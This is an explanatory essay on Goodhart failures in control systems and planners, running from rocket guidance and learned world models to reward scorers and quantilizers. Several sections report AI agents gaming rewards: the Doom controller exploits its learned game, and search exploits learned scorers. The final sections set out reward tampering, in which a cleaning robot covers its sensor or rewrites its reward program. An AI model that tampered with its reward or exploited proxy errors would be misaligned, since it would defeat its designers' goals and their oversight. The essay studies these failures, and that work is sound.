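The formula still has an advantage, because such a simple problem has few isolated errors to exploit. The forecast cost is a parabola in *u* with a single lowest point, and a small error in the model moves that point only a little. If the thrusters are 10 per cent stronger than the model assumes, the ideal gain is 0.591 instead of 0.618, and using 0.618 anyway raises the cost by about 0.15 per cent. An error in thruster strength also shifts all the forecasts together, so it can't make one odd manoeuvre in a million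 look excellent, as an error in a large neural network can. Even if such a manoeuvre existed, the formula involves no search that could find it.

The simple linear model has no limit on thrust, so when the rocket is 10 kilometres from the path, the formula gives a correction of 6,180 metres in one step.

### Why feedback tolerates a wrong model

The regulator copes with errors far larger than 10 per cent. It returns to the path as long as the thrusters are less than 3.24 times as strong as the model assumes. A controller that calculated all its corrections at the start, without measuring its position again, would apply −6.18, −2.36, −0.90 and so on, adding up to −10. If the thrusters were twice as strong as modelled, it would end up 10 metres off on the other side. With the same thrusters, the regulator would go from 10 metres to −2.36 and then to 0.56.

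John Wentworth's *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021) offers a way to explain the difference. Suppose someone wants the heaviest rock in a pile that doesn't exceed a reference weight. They can compare the rocks on a balance, one pair at a time, which is a search in the territory. Or they can weigh every rock, enter the results in a spreadsheet and search that, which is a search in a map. The procedure can be the same either way. The spreadsheet is more useful later, because it can be used to answer other questions about the same rocks, but more can go wrong. The scale may drift, someone may mistype a number, or nobody may be able to find the winning rock in the pile again. The first method only requires the balance to work. Wentworth's more typical example of this advantage is a feedback controller that works with a slightly wrong model.

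The regulator's gain comes from a model, but each new reading of *x* comes from the real rocket and includes the actual effect of the last correction. The model therefore only has to be accurate enough for each correction to shrink the error. The blind plan relies on the model at every step. Feedback isn't always safer, though. If the thrusters are four times as strong as the model assumes, the blind controller stops 30 metres off course, while the regulator's error keeps growing because each correction overshoots by more than the last.

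Wentworth counts thermostats and heat-seeking missiles as searching in the territory, a looser use of "search" than Demski's. One commenter objected that the essay never defines the word. The distinction is still useful here without a definition, because it separates where a controller gets its information from how it computes.

Theory gives an even stronger guarantee for regulators that act continuously instead of in steps. The lecture notes *Guaranteed gain and phase margins for LQR* derive it for any linear model and cost that meet the standard conditions. The system stays stable if the actuator is at least half as strong as modelled, with no upper limit, or if it lags by up to 60 degrees (a sixth of a cycle), but not necessarily if both errors occur together. Engineers call these two tolerances the gain margin and the phase margin.

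### Doyle's counterexample

That guarantee requires the controller to measure the whole state. A rocket may have only noisy readings of its position and have to infer its velocity. The usual remedy is a Kalman filter, which estimates the state by blending the readings with a model's predictions, as the missile did when a cloud hid its target. Feeding this estimate into the regulator as if it were the true state gives linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. It is optimal when the model is right and the noise is normally distributed. In their lecture slides *Control System Design*, Bernhardsson and Åström mention its use in the space programme and in aircraft design, where good models are often available.

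In 1978 the control theorist John Doyle showed by a counterexample that LQG has no guaranteed margins. For any tolerance, however small, there is an LQG problem whose optimal controller has less. Venkataraman and Seiler reworked his example for a controller that acts ten times a second. The system is unstable without control, and the controller measures only one of its two state variables. The optimal controller stabilizes the system only if the actuator has between 0.9802 and 1.0007 times its modelled strength, so an actuator 0.1% too strong makes it unstable.

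Wentworth's distinction helps explain how adding a filter can do this. The filter uses the model to predict the effect of each action, so the controller's response to a reading now depends on a map. The margins in Doyle's example also shrink as the designer puts less weight on saving control effort relative to accuracy.

Venkataraman and Seiler then treated the same problem as reinforcement learning and searched for the best controller with four adjustable numbers, using 30,000 random starting points and improving each in 100 small steps. To save time, they computed each controller's expected reward exactly instead of estimating it from simulated runs. The best controller they found had a cost about 8 per cent above the optimum and was stable only for actuator strengths between 0.9633 and 1.0109 times the modelled value. The search happened at design time and was not internal planning, but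 it shows that a controller found by search can be fragile too. This controller performed worse than the optimal one but tolerated slightly more error, as the sluggish controller did in the thruster example. To widen the margins, Venkataraman and Seiler disturbed the actuator at random during training, which gives up some performance.

Learning from data doesn't remove the difficulty. In *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) proved a lower bound on the extra cost of a learned controller over the optimal one. It applies to any algorithm that turns a fixed set of recordings into a stabilising linear controller, whether or not it builds a model to do so. The bound depends on how sensitive the cost is to errors in the system's parameters, and on how much information the recordings contain about those parameters. Some classic fragile systems, including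 a variant of Doyle's, therefore take a great deal of data to learn to control. The bound still holds when the controller is given a longer history of past readings, a common trick in reinforcement learning.

### Rockets that optimise in flight

A landing rocket has limits that the LQR formula ignores. Its engine has a maximum thrust and a minimum below which it won't run, and its tanks hold a limited amount of fuel. The Apollo Moon landers used polynomial formulae for guidance because engineers judged them close enough to optimal and far simpler than solving for the optimum.

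Manheim's rocket of 2019 could only stay near a path that its engineers had chosen beforehand, but by then SpaceX's Falcon 9 booster had been computing its own landing paths for several years. Lars Blackmore of SpaceX explains why in *Autonomous Precision Landing of Space Rockets* (2016). Winds push the returning booster around, yet it must land within about 10 metres of its target on a floating platform, and its speed must reach zero exactly when its height does. If it stops too high, it starts to climb again, and the only option is to cut the engines and fall. The computer has a fraction of a second to find a path from the booster's current position. The booster will crash if the computer doesn't find a path in time, and it may run out of fuel and crash if the path is wasteful.

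SpaceX meets this deadline with convex optimisation. A convex cost function is shaped like a bowl, so a solver that keeps going downhill reaches the lowest point without getting stuck in a lesser dip. The set of allowed actions must also be convex, so anything halfway between two allowed actions must be allowed too. Rocket thrust doesn't meet this condition, because halfway between full thrust to the left and full thrust to the right is zero thrust, which a running engine can't provide.

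Açıkmeşe and Ploen (2007), in *Convex Programming Approach to Powered Descent Guidance for Mars Landing*, showed how to handle such limits when minimising the fuel for a Mars landing, using a technique now called lossless convexification. They add an extra variable that must stay between the minimum and maximum thrust, and require only that the real thrust not exceed it. This makes the problem convex but also allows thrusts that the engine can't produce. Under certain mathematical conditions, however, the optimal solution always has the thrust exactly equal to the extra variable, so the engine can deliver it. The model is deliberately too permissive, which would normally let the optimiser exploit the error, but the proof shows that the optimum doesn't do so when those conditions hold.

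The method has a long flight record. Behçet Açıkmeşe's slides for NASA, *Convex Optimization-based Trajectory Planning and Control* (2024), describe test flights from 2012 to 2014. The early flights followed paths computed in advance, and later ones followed paths computed on board. In one 2013 test, the vehicle diverted by 800 metres. Blue Origin has since built its guidance for Moon landings on the same results.

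For a convex problem, the solver finds the best path if any path is possible and otherwise proves that there is none. These guarantees apply only to the rocket in the model, so engineers use feedback to handle differences between it and the real rocket. A simpler controller keeps the rocket near the planned path, and the computer can plan again from the rocket's latest position.

When no path reaches the target, the optimiser in *Minimum-Landing-Error Powered-Descent Guidance for Mars Landing Using Convex Optimization* (Blackmore, Açıkmeşe and Scharf, 2010) finds the path that lands as close to it as possible. Ngo's contrast between aiming at a target and scoring outcomes matters here, because a target alone doesn't determine which miss is best. Ranking misses also means that the objective can be wrong even if every prediction is right. For example, the nearest reachable point may be in a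 boulder field, which would make distance from the target a poor proxy for a good landing.

### Does a convex solver count as a search?

A typical solver of this kind starts from a rough schedule of thrusts, uses the slope and curvature of the problem to compute a better one, and repeats until it can show that almost no improvement is left. This is selection by the criteria in *Selection vs Control*, because the rocket acts only on the final schedule. Demski thinks even an algorithm that considers only small changes to its last attempt is selecting.

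Whether it is also internal planning is less certain. Like Newton's method, the solver computes each schedule from the previous one and doesn't need to compare them. In some solvers, the intermediate schedules don't obey the model's physics until near the end, so the rocket couldn't fly the earlier ones. When engineers can't make a problem convex, they need something closer to search. In sequential convex programming, the computer solves a convex approximation, builds a new approximation around the answer and repeats. It may settle on a path that is better only than nearby paths, so a different starting guess can lead to a different landing.

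Demski's guess is fairly accurate here if convex solvers count as selection. When a rocket had a good model, a hard task and enough computing power, its engineers put an optimiser inside the controller. The classification hardly matters for the effect of a modelling error, because every correct method of solving a convex problem reaches the same lowest forecast cost, and none of them can detect that the forecast is wrong.

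### Solving the problem beforehand

Model predictive control plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. The computer normally solves a new optimisation problem at every step. MathWorks' documentation page *Explicit MPC* notes that the time this takes can vary a lot from one step to the next, which makes the method unsuitable for a system that needs each answer within microseconds.

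Explicit model predictive control does the optimization at design time. In *The explicit linear quadratic regulator for constrained systems*, Bemporad, Morari and colleagues (2002) showed that with a linear model, a quadratic cost and limits on states and actions, the best action is a piecewise linear function of the state. The possible states divide into regions, each with its own simple formula, and engineers can compute and store the regions and formulas before the controller runs.

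In the scalar example, suppose the rocket's thrusters can't correct by more than 5 metres per step. The stored solution then has three parts: correct by −5 if *x* is above 8.09, by +5 if *x* is below −8.09, and by −0.618*x* in between. The flight computer checks which region the rocket is in and applies the formula. Larger problems can need a great many regions, so the method suits small systems best.

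A stored controller takes the same action in every state as one that solves the same problem in flight, so both fail in the same way. If the thrusters were four times too strong, either controller would repeatedly move this rocket from 10 metres to −10 and back until the fuel ran out.

An on-board optimiser recovers more easily than a stored controller. If the rocket measures its real thrust, the optimiser can use the new figure at the next step, whereas someone has to recompute the stored controller's regions. Blackmore notes that a hardware failure may force a landing rocket to replan several times. A stored solution would cover this only if its designers had prepared for that particular failure, but they can check every region of it before launch.

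## Robot planners that search a learned model

Engineers can write down a rocket's physics and can often make the problem of planning its landing convex. They can do neither for a robot hand reaching for a mug, where a small change in one movement can decide whether the mug slips. Researchers therefore often train a neural network on recordings of earlier movements and use it as the model, and the robot looks for a plan by running many candidates through it. These robots are the clearest case for Demski's guess, because their programmers wrote the selection process into the code.

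### One decision, step by step

Most of these robots use model predictive control, replanning after every step. Many find each plan with the cross-entropy method, which goes back to a 1997 paper by Reuven Rubinstein.

Suppose a robot has to slide a mug 30 centimetres along a table in five short pushes. A candidate plan is a list of five forces. The computer starts with a bell curve of possible forces for each push, centred on a first guess, and draws 500 plans at random from these curves. For each plan, the model predicts where the first push will leave the mug, then uses that position to predict the result of the second push, and so on through the fifth. This sequence of predictions is called a rollout. A scoring function then grades each rollout, in this example by the distance between the mug's final predicted position and the 30-centimetre mark.

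The computer keeps the best 50 lists. It moves the centre of each bell curve to the average force among those 50, sets the curve's width to their spread, and draws 500 new lists. After a few rounds the curves are narrow. The robot makes only the first push of the resulting plan, checks where the mug actually went, and starts again. *Bilinear World Models* (2026) points out that the method treats the model as a black box. The method doesn't use the slope of the problem, as a convex solver does, so it works with any model that can produce a prediction.

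Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, built an early system of this kind, PETS. Its model consists of five neural networks, each trained on a different resampling of the same data. PETS scores a plan by its average reward over 20 simulated runs spread across the networks. After each trial, it adds what actually happened to its data and retrains the networks. On the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, PETS matched proximal policy optimisation, a standard method that doesn't use a model, with 125 times less experience. The team also tested the value of searching in repeated rounds, using a perfect simulator as the model, and found that five rounds of 500 candidates did much better than 2,500 candidates drawn at random all at once.

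A more recent system, *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023), looks only three steps ahead. It accounts for later rewards by adding the output of a value function, a network that estimates the total reward still to come from a given state. To choose each action, it evaluates about 3,000 candidate action sequences in six rounds of 512, and a learned policy suggests 24 of the 512 in each round. It refines the candidates with model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which is closely related to the cross-entropy method and averages the candidates, giving more weight to those that score higher. TD-MPC2 learned 104 simulated tasks with the same settings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranks it among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control but lists reliability in deployment as an open problem.

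The cross-entropy method is still widely used. The robot in *Visuo-Tactile World Models* (2026) has a model of sight and touch, and uses the method to search for actions whose predicted result looks like a picture of the goal. *DexLatentWorld* (2026) uses it to plan the motion of points on a hand and an object, and *LaLa-World* (2026) uses it with a model that takes actions written as sentences.

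All these systems use a model and a scoring function to compare candidates at run time, as Demski guessed. The robot never carries out the candidates it discards, so this is selection in the strict sense. But engineers chose to add the search, and they can leave it out when it takes too much computation. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), researchers tried to plan with a large model of what a four-legged robot would see as it pushed a cube. Even with a single planning round per action and several other shortcuts, planning in real time took at least 16 of Nvidia's H200 data-centre processors for 128 rollouts. The researchers instead trained a policy inside the model and had the robot act from that. A more detailed model can therefore make search at run time less likely.

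### The optimizer's curse

In a simple case, we can calculate how much a search's bias towards overrated plans inflates the winning forecast. Suppose the true values of the candidate plans are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model's error on each plan is another independent draw from the same distribution, and its forecast is the plan's true value plus this error.

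| Candidates | Average forecast for the winner | Average true value of the winner | Average true value of the best plan available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

This is regressional Goodhart, and the chosen plan is again worth half its forecast because value and error vary equally. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. Although every forecast in the example is unbiased, the chosen plan falls short of its forecast on average. The shortfall grows with the number of candidates, from 1.09 with ten to 2.29 with a thousand.

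More search still helps here, because the winner's true value also rises. Halving every forecast would make the forecasts right on average without changing the ranking. The curse does harm when the planner compares the winner with an option whose value it knows more accurately. Suppose leaving the mug alone has a known value of 2. The best of 100 plans has a forecast value of 3.55 but a true value of 1.77, so the robot pushes the mug when it shouldn't. The curse also does harm when the model's forecasts are more reliable for some plans than for others, as with the lander's exotic burns.

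Heavy-tailed errors, where huge errors are rare but still occur often enough to matter, are more dangerous. Suppose that one forecast in a hundred has an error with a standard deviation of 20 instead of 1. The winner's true value is then about 1.0 with ten candidates and 1.2 with a hundred, but only 0.1 with a thousand, so the planner would do better to stop at a hundred. A thousand candidates include about ten forecasts with the larger error spread, and the highest of these, at around 30, exceeds the forecast for every ordinary plan. If the errors follow a distribution with a truly heavy tail, such as Student's *t*, while the true values stay normal, the winner's expected value falls back towards that of a randomly picked plan as the number of candidates grows.

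The assumption that errors are independent also fails in real planners. Two slightly different plans take the robot through nearly the same states, so the model makes nearly the same errors on both. The cross-entropy method increases the effect of these shared errors because each round samples plans near the previous round's highest-scoring ones. If a plan survived the first round because an error raised its score, the next round tries hundreds of similar plans and keeps the ones whose scores the error raises most.

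### A policy selected inside a learned game

In the best-known example of this, *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) used a scenario from the video game *Doom* in which monsters across a room throw fireballs that the player has to dodge. They recorded 10,000 rounds of random play, then trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers and another to predict the next frame's numbers and whether the player was about to die. Together these networks formed a learned version of the game. An evolutionary algorithm then adjusted a controller's 1,088 weights to make it survive as long as possible in the learned version. A round lasts at most 2,100 time steps, about a minute, and the task counts as solved at an average survival time of 750 steps.

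The learned game has a temperature setting that controls how random its events are. Ha and Schmidhuber evolved controllers at five temperatures and tested each in the real game.

| Temperature | Steps survived in the learned game | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play survives about 210 steps in the real game, so the two controllers that looked nearly perfect had learned nothing useful. In early experiments, one controller found a way of moving that kept the monsters from shooting at all in some rounds. It could also move in ways that put out fireballs as they began to form. This is extremal Goodhart, because the learned game copied the original fairly well for the kind of play in the recordings, but the search for long survival led to behaviour far outside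 them. The controller also received the predicting network's internal state as an input, which made it easier to find movements that manipulated the game.

The lowest temperature caused a different problem, because the monsters never fired, whatever the player did. Almost any controller would have got a nearly perfect score, which left no basis for selecting between them. Raising the temperature fixed this and made tricks less dependable, but at 1.30 the learned game was so hard that the controllers learned less from it. Only tests in the real game showed that 1.15 was best, and even there the scores varied widely from round to round.

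The finished controller computes each movement as a fixed weighted sum of its inputs, without searching. The search took place at design time, and the mistake carried over into the controller. Inspecting such a controller would reveal no planning algorithm, although a selection process caused the failure.

The same work includes evidence against Demski's inference that a controller with a model plans with it. In a car-racing game, a controller that received only the compressed frame scored 632. When it also received the internal state of the predicting network, which carries information about what is likely to come next, it scored 906. Ha and Schmidhuber remark that the driver achieves this improvement without rolling out possible futures. It uses a predictive model at run time but does not compare actions.

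DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, build on this design. Both learn a model and train a policy on rollouts inside it, so most of the optimisation happens before the agent acts. According to Hansen and colleagues, DreamerV3 has done well in Atari games and Minecraft, but in their tests it had difficulty with fine object manipulation. The models have improved a great deal since 2018, so a policy has fewer errors to exploit. But training still reinforces any behaviour whose value the model overestimates, and a policy that has learned such behaviour keeps it until it is retrained.

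### How much exploitation to expect

Better models may never remove the problem entirely. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that does better in the real world. The paper proves that, over any rich enough set of policies, a model whose ranking differs at all from the true one must reverse at least one pair, excluding models that rank every policy equally. However, the two policies may be almost equally good, and a search may never find them. The paper acknowledges that small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter for safety.

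Its bound on the size of the reversals has more practical use. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and let δ be the model's largest error in the probability of any event after a single step. No reversal can exceed ε in both rankings as long as the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that count, stays below √(ε/δ). If δ is 0.001, a horizon of 10 steps limits the reversal to 0.1 out of a maximum total reward of 10, or 1%. A horizon of 100 steps raises the limit to 10 out of 100, or 10%. However, δ is the worst case over all states and actions, including those missing from the data, so a robot's designers will rarely know it.

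Comparisons of planners' predicted and actual returns give mixed results. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) makes this comparison in a simulated navigation task. Every planner overestimated its return, by 2.05 to 2.19 points when looking 10 steps ahead and 2.41 to 2.56 when looking 30 steps ahead. The researchers had expected some overestimation because they deliberately fitted the value function to the better outcomes in the data. They found no evidence that their own planner, which follows gradients as a convex solver does, exploited the model more than random sampling did. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small gaps on one task, swinging up a two-link pendulum, and suggests that a short horizon and constant replanning kept them small.

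When a plan performs worse than the model predicted, that doesn't prove the search exploited the model's errors, because the predictions may be just as much too high for the plans the search rejected. A better test is to vary the amount of search and hold everything else fixed.

### When search makes an agent worse

*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this sort on two similar agents. The researchers removed the search from TD-MPC2, which normally uses it, and added the same search to MR.Q, which normally acts directly from a policy. MR.Q learns a model only because doing so helps its networks represent the world well.

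Across 17 simulated tasks, search helped TD-MPC2 in 12 and MR.Q in one. The accuracy of the models didn't explain the difference. In a task where a humanoid has to stand up, MR.Q's forecasts of a plan's value were off by about 4 points and TD-MPC2's by about 41, yet search lowered MR.Q's score by 757 points and raised TD-MPC2's by 234.

The team traced the trouble to the value function. During training, the agent adjusts its estimate for an action towards the reward it received plus the estimated value of the action its policy would take next. When search chooses the actions in the real world, the agent may never try the one its policy would have taken. If the value function overrates that untried action in some state, no experience corrects the error. The overestimate spreads to the states that lead there and raises the scores of plans that end there. Using search in the training updates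 as well would remove the mismatch, but with the usual settings each update would need 256 searches.

Adding search to MR.Q inflated its value estimates in nearly every task. The exception in performance was a four-legged runner, the task with the least overestimation. This correlation alone doesn't show that overestimation hurts performance, but the results of a remedy support that explanation. The remedy was to train ten value functions and use the lowest of their estimates, both in training and in scoring plans. On one group of tasks, scaled so that an older algorithm gets about 1, MR.Q scored 1.46 without search, 0.67 with search, and 1.54 with search and the ten value functions. On humanoids with working hands, the scores were 0.31, 0.38 and 0.58. On a third group they were 0.84, 0.65 and 0.81, so there the agent did slightly better without search.

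Search can also fail when the model and the value function are both correct. Chang and colleagues imagine a chain of states with ten possible actions in each, where one action leads onward and the other nine lead to a dead end. A thousand random sequences of three actions include the right one with a probability of 0.63. With a thousand sequences of ten actions, the probability falls to one in ten million. A better model could not help, because the generator never proposes the good plan in the first place. An agent that took the action with the highest true value in each state would get through the chain.

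### When the objective is learned too

In those experiments, programmers supplied the reward. A robot may also have to learn what people want by asking which of two clips they prefer. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) tested such robots in simulation and used the simulator itself as the model, so every prediction was right and only the learned scorer could be wrong. Their planner started from a policy that imitated recorded behaviour. At each step it scored 256 variations on that policy's plan and combined them by MPPI. Gentle search gave better-scoring plans only a little more weight than the others, while hard search gave nearly all the weight to the top plan.

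On the half-cheetah, moving from gentle to hard search raised the true return from 884 to 980 when the planner had the true reward, but lowered it from 480 to 262 when the planner used a scorer learned from crowd workers' choices. In another test, a robot arm had to open a drawer. The imitating policy opened it in all ten runs, while hard search with a scorer trained on 300 human comparisons opened it in none of 20. In one recorded hard-search run, the arm pulled at the air about 10 centimetres short of the handle.

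That scorer had agreed with 97 per cent of the human judgements held back for testing. But the person comparing the clips had found 55 of the 300 pairs too close to call, and the planner had to rank pairs like these because it compares small variations on one plan. Another scorer for the drawer task ranked 88 per cent of the held-back pairs correctly, but its scores for the planner's own candidates had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true values. Test accuracy measures how well a scorer judges typical behaviour, but a planner's search also reaches unusual behaviour.

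The failures took two forms. In some tasks, the scorer's rating of the whole run rose as the true return fell, which Bakshi and Bose read as extremal Goodhart. In others, both fell, which they read as the optimizer's curse repeated at every step, with the robot dropping one promising plan for the next before any of them could work. They describe both readings as interpretations. But in the window-opening task, search raised the return from 295 to between 375 and 392. The tasks are simple, most results rest on ten runs, and Bakshi and Bose used the language model Claude for the code, derivations and text, which they say they reviewed.

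### Remedies and their costs

*Ensembles* average out errors. In the example with normal distributions, suppose five models make independent errors and the planner ranks plans by the average of their forecasts. The top-ranked of 100 candidates then has a forecast value of 2.75 and a true value of 2.29, compared with 3.55 and 1.77 for a single model. In the tests by Chua and colleagues, ensembles of networks that predict a range of outcomes did best on all but the simplest task, and single networks that predict one outcome did worst. Using five models takes five times as much computation for training and prediction. The gain shrinks if the models make similar errors, as they tend to do after learning from the same data. Bakshi and Bose found that the true spread of errors was up to 2.8 times as large as disagreement within an ensemble suggested.

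*Uncertainty penalties* lower the scores of plans whose outcomes the model can't predict reliably. Two methods from 2020 use them to train policies from fixed recordings, so they can't test doubtful predictions in the real world. MOPO subtracts a multiple of the model's estimated uncertainty from each predicted reward. MOReL treats any step with too much uncertainty as leading to a low-reward state the agent can't leave. Both methods discourage plans that the model overrates for lack of data, but they also discourage unfamiliar plans that are actually good.

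The size of the penalty therefore matters. Hansen and colleagues added an uncertainty penalty to a TD-MPC2 agent trained on recordings of 80 tasks, measuring uncertainty by how much the agent's value functions disagreed. The average score rose from 56.5 without a penalty to 62.0 with a moderate one, then fell to 44.1 when the penalty was ten times larger. A penalty based on disagreement also can't detect an error that all members of an ensemble share. In the drawer task, hard search with the penalty succeeded in all ten runs with a scorer trained on 500 computer-generated comparisons, but in only one of ten with the scorer trained on human comparisons.

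Short horizons give errors less time to build up and leave fewer action sequences to search, but the planner can't account for consequences beyond the horizon. Bakshi and Bose saw this in a one-legged hopper whose planner looked 20 steps ahead. Even with the true reward, searching harder lowered its return from 575 to 396, because the planner chose movements that earned high reward for 20 steps and led to a fall soon after. A value function can estimate the return beyond the horizon, as in TD-MPC2, but the planner may then exploit errors in the value function instead of errors in the model.

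A *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits the search by drawing a plan at random from, say, the best-scoring tenth of the candidates instead of taking the top one. With normally distributed errors, the plan it draws is worth about 1.24 on average, compared with 2.29 for the top-scoring of a thousand plans. In the example with occasional wild errors, the quantilizer still gets about 1.2, while the top-scoring of a thousand gets 0.1.

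A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 10% of candidate plans makes no plan more than ten times as likely as it would be in a random draw from all the candidates. If one candidate in a million would cause a disaster, the chance of choosing one is at most 1 in 100,000. This guarantee is useful only if the source of the candidates can be trusted, as with a policy that imitates careful humans. It also weakens quickly with repeated choices, because the factors multiply. If a robot quantilizes separately at each of 20 steps, a sequence of actions can become up to 10²⁰ times as likely, and a bound that large doesn't guarantee anything.

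Bakshi and Bose prove a related bound for a planner that spreads its choice evenly over the best *k* of *N* candidates. If the scorer's errors have a standard deviation of σ across the candidates, the true gain over an average candidate can fall short of the predicted gain by at most σ√(*N*/*k* − 1). That limit is about 16σ for the single best of 256 candidates and about 3σ for the best tenth. σ is the only property of the errors used in the bound. They note that a tighter kind of bound holds for well-behaved errors but fails when the errors have heavy tails.

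They built a planner on this idea. It first gets rankings of 100 pairs of its own candidates, and the less the scorer agrees with those rankings, the less hard the planner searches. With rankings taken from the true returns, which a real robot wouldn't have, the planner succeeded in every run of the drawer task and of another task in which the arm slides a plate. But it kept only 86 to 94 per cent of the imitating policy's return, so the robot would have done better on those tasks without searching. When the rankings came from the person whose comparisons had trained the scorer, the drawer opened in only five of ten runs, because the rankings shared the scorer's bias. With a second person's rankings, it opened in all ten.

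The most effective remedy they tried was to collect data on the planner's own attempts. They used half of their 500 computer-generated comparisons on these attempts, and the drawer task's return under hard search rose from 504 to 834. Adding an uncertainty penalty raised it to 975, above the imitating policy's 898. PETS similarly retrains its model after every trial, so the true result of any plan it overrated soon appears in its data. The robot has to carry out some of those overrated plans first, which is a minor problem in a simulator but can be a serious one with a real arm.

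## A planner that can alter its own reward signal

The simulated robots in Bakshi and Bose's tests exploited a learned scorer's mistakes but could not alter the scorer itself. A real robot may be able to raise its reward by interfering with whatever produces it, for example by covering a sensor the reward depends on or changing the reward program on a computer it can reach. This is called wireheading or reward tampering. Wireheading, the older name, refers to a 1954 experiment in which rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre kept pressing the button that switched it on and neglected to eat.

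Demski had never been comfortable counting wireheading as one of the four Goodhart types, although it seems to involve a proxy (the reward signal) and a goal (what the designers wanted the signal to measure). An engineer can point to the signal and compare the two. Demski made reinforcement learners an exception to the view that a controller's goal is a matter of interpretation, because they definitely respond to one specific form of feedback.

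### Three planners with the same search

Suppose a cleaning robot has a dirt sensor that reports how clean the floor is. If the robot cleans, the floor's true cleanliness and the sensor's reading will both be 10. If it drops a cloth over the sensor, the true cleanliness will stay at 0, but the sensor will detect no dirt and report 12. The robot's planner predicts the result of each action, scores it and picks the action with the higher score. Three versions of this planner differ only in their model or their utility function.

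Planner A has a correct model and scores the predicted sensor report. Since 12 is more than 10, it covers the sensor.

Planner B has the same correct model but scores the predicted cleanliness of the floor. Since 10 is more than 0, it cleans.

Planner C also scores predicted cleanliness, but its model is wrong. Nobody covered the sensor while the robot collected its training data, so good reports and clean floors always went together, and the model learned that a good report makes the floor clean. It predicts that covering the sensor will raise the report to 12 and therefore the floor's cleanliness to 12, so Planner C covers the sensor.

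Planners A and C look the same to someone watching the robot, but an engineer could tell them apart by checking how clean each model predicts the floor will be under a covered sensor. Planner A's model gives 0 and planner C's gives 12. The fault is in A's utility function and in C's model, so a repair for one does not fix the other. If C covers the sensor once and then gets an accurate measurement of the floor from another instrument, it can correct its model, and from then on it will clean. The same measurement would not change planner A, because its model had already predicted a dirty floor and its utility function doesn't depend on the floor.

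A more accurate model can make planner A behave worse. Suppose its model wrongly predicted that a covered sensor reports 0. The robot would clean the floor, and its designers might think its utility function was fine. The robot would start covering the sensor only after more experience corrected the model.

These failures also need much less search than those in the last section, since there are only two candidates and no random errors. A longer search matters only because it is more likely to include covering the sensor as an option.

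### Which type of Goodhart failure is it?

Manheim and Garrabrant divide causal Goodhart by where someone intervenes. Someone may act on a shared cause of the measure and the goal, as when a teacher drills general exam technique and two tests then agree less than they used to. They may instead act on a link in the causal chain between the goal and the measure, or set the measure directly, which Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation. Their example is a teacher who changes pupils' grades without teaching them anything more. Covering a dirt sensor is also metric manipulation.

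Manheim and Garrabrant add that causal Goodhart can occur without any uncertainty or misunderstanding of how the measure relates to the goal. The teacher knows that changing a grade teaches nobody anything. Planner A, whose model is perfect, fits this account and counts against Demski's suggestion that causal failure in a planner is a kind of model error. His suggestion does fit planner C.

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect by reference to the goal that the optimiser intends. If the optimiser is planner A, there is no failure, since it aims for high sensor reports and gets them. The designers do lose, because they wanted a clean floor and used the reports as a proxy for it. From their side, the robot is a second agent whose incentive they chose badly. Manheim and Garrabrant put such cases under adversarial Goodhart and call them cobra effects, after a story, possibly untrue,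 that British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them. They note that the breeders' trick is itself a form of metric manipulation. Covering the sensor can therefore count as causal Goodhart, adversarial Goodhart or no Goodhart failure at all, depending on whose goal is meant, which may be why Demski was never comfortable with any of the labels.

Tampering doesn't require a planner either. If a robot with no model accidentally drops a cloth on its sensor and receives 12 points, training strengthens that behaviour, so the robot may keep dropping cloths without predicting what they will do. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, leave open whether tampering requires advanced causal reasoning, and cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that competence often precedes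 comprehension. The fault lies in the reward that trained this robot, which has no planner to repair.

The same example limits Demski's point about feedback, because the reward signal shows only what the training algorithm responds to. A trained robot is like planner A only if it also predicts reward and tries to increase it.

### Taking the reward away

Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) argues that reinforcement learning in the real world can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, which is not what people want. Dewey's alternative is the observation-utility agent, which has its own utility function and receives no reward from outside. It predicts the whole history of observations and actions that would follow from each plan, and applies the function to that history.

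The difference shows up if the cleaning robot has a third option of rewriting the program that turns sensor reports into reward so that it always outputs 100.

| Action | True cleanliness | Sensor report | Reward paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the floor | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cover the sensor | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Rewrite the reward program | 0 | 0 | 100 |

An agent that maximises reward rewrites its reward program. Planner A is instead an observation-utility agent that counts sensor reports. It scores the three actions 10, 12 and 0, so it covers the sensor and leaves the reward program alone. Because planner A computes the score itself, it has no reason to tamper with the reward program, but the sensor is still unprotected.

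Because the history includes the robot's own actions, the designers could deduct points whenever the robot covers the sensor, but they would have to anticipate every such trick. Everitt and colleagues observe that if some fixed policy reliably does the task, a function of the history that avoids the problem must exist, because it can give reward only as long as the agent follows that policy. They add that this is of little use, since programming the policy directly would usually be easier.

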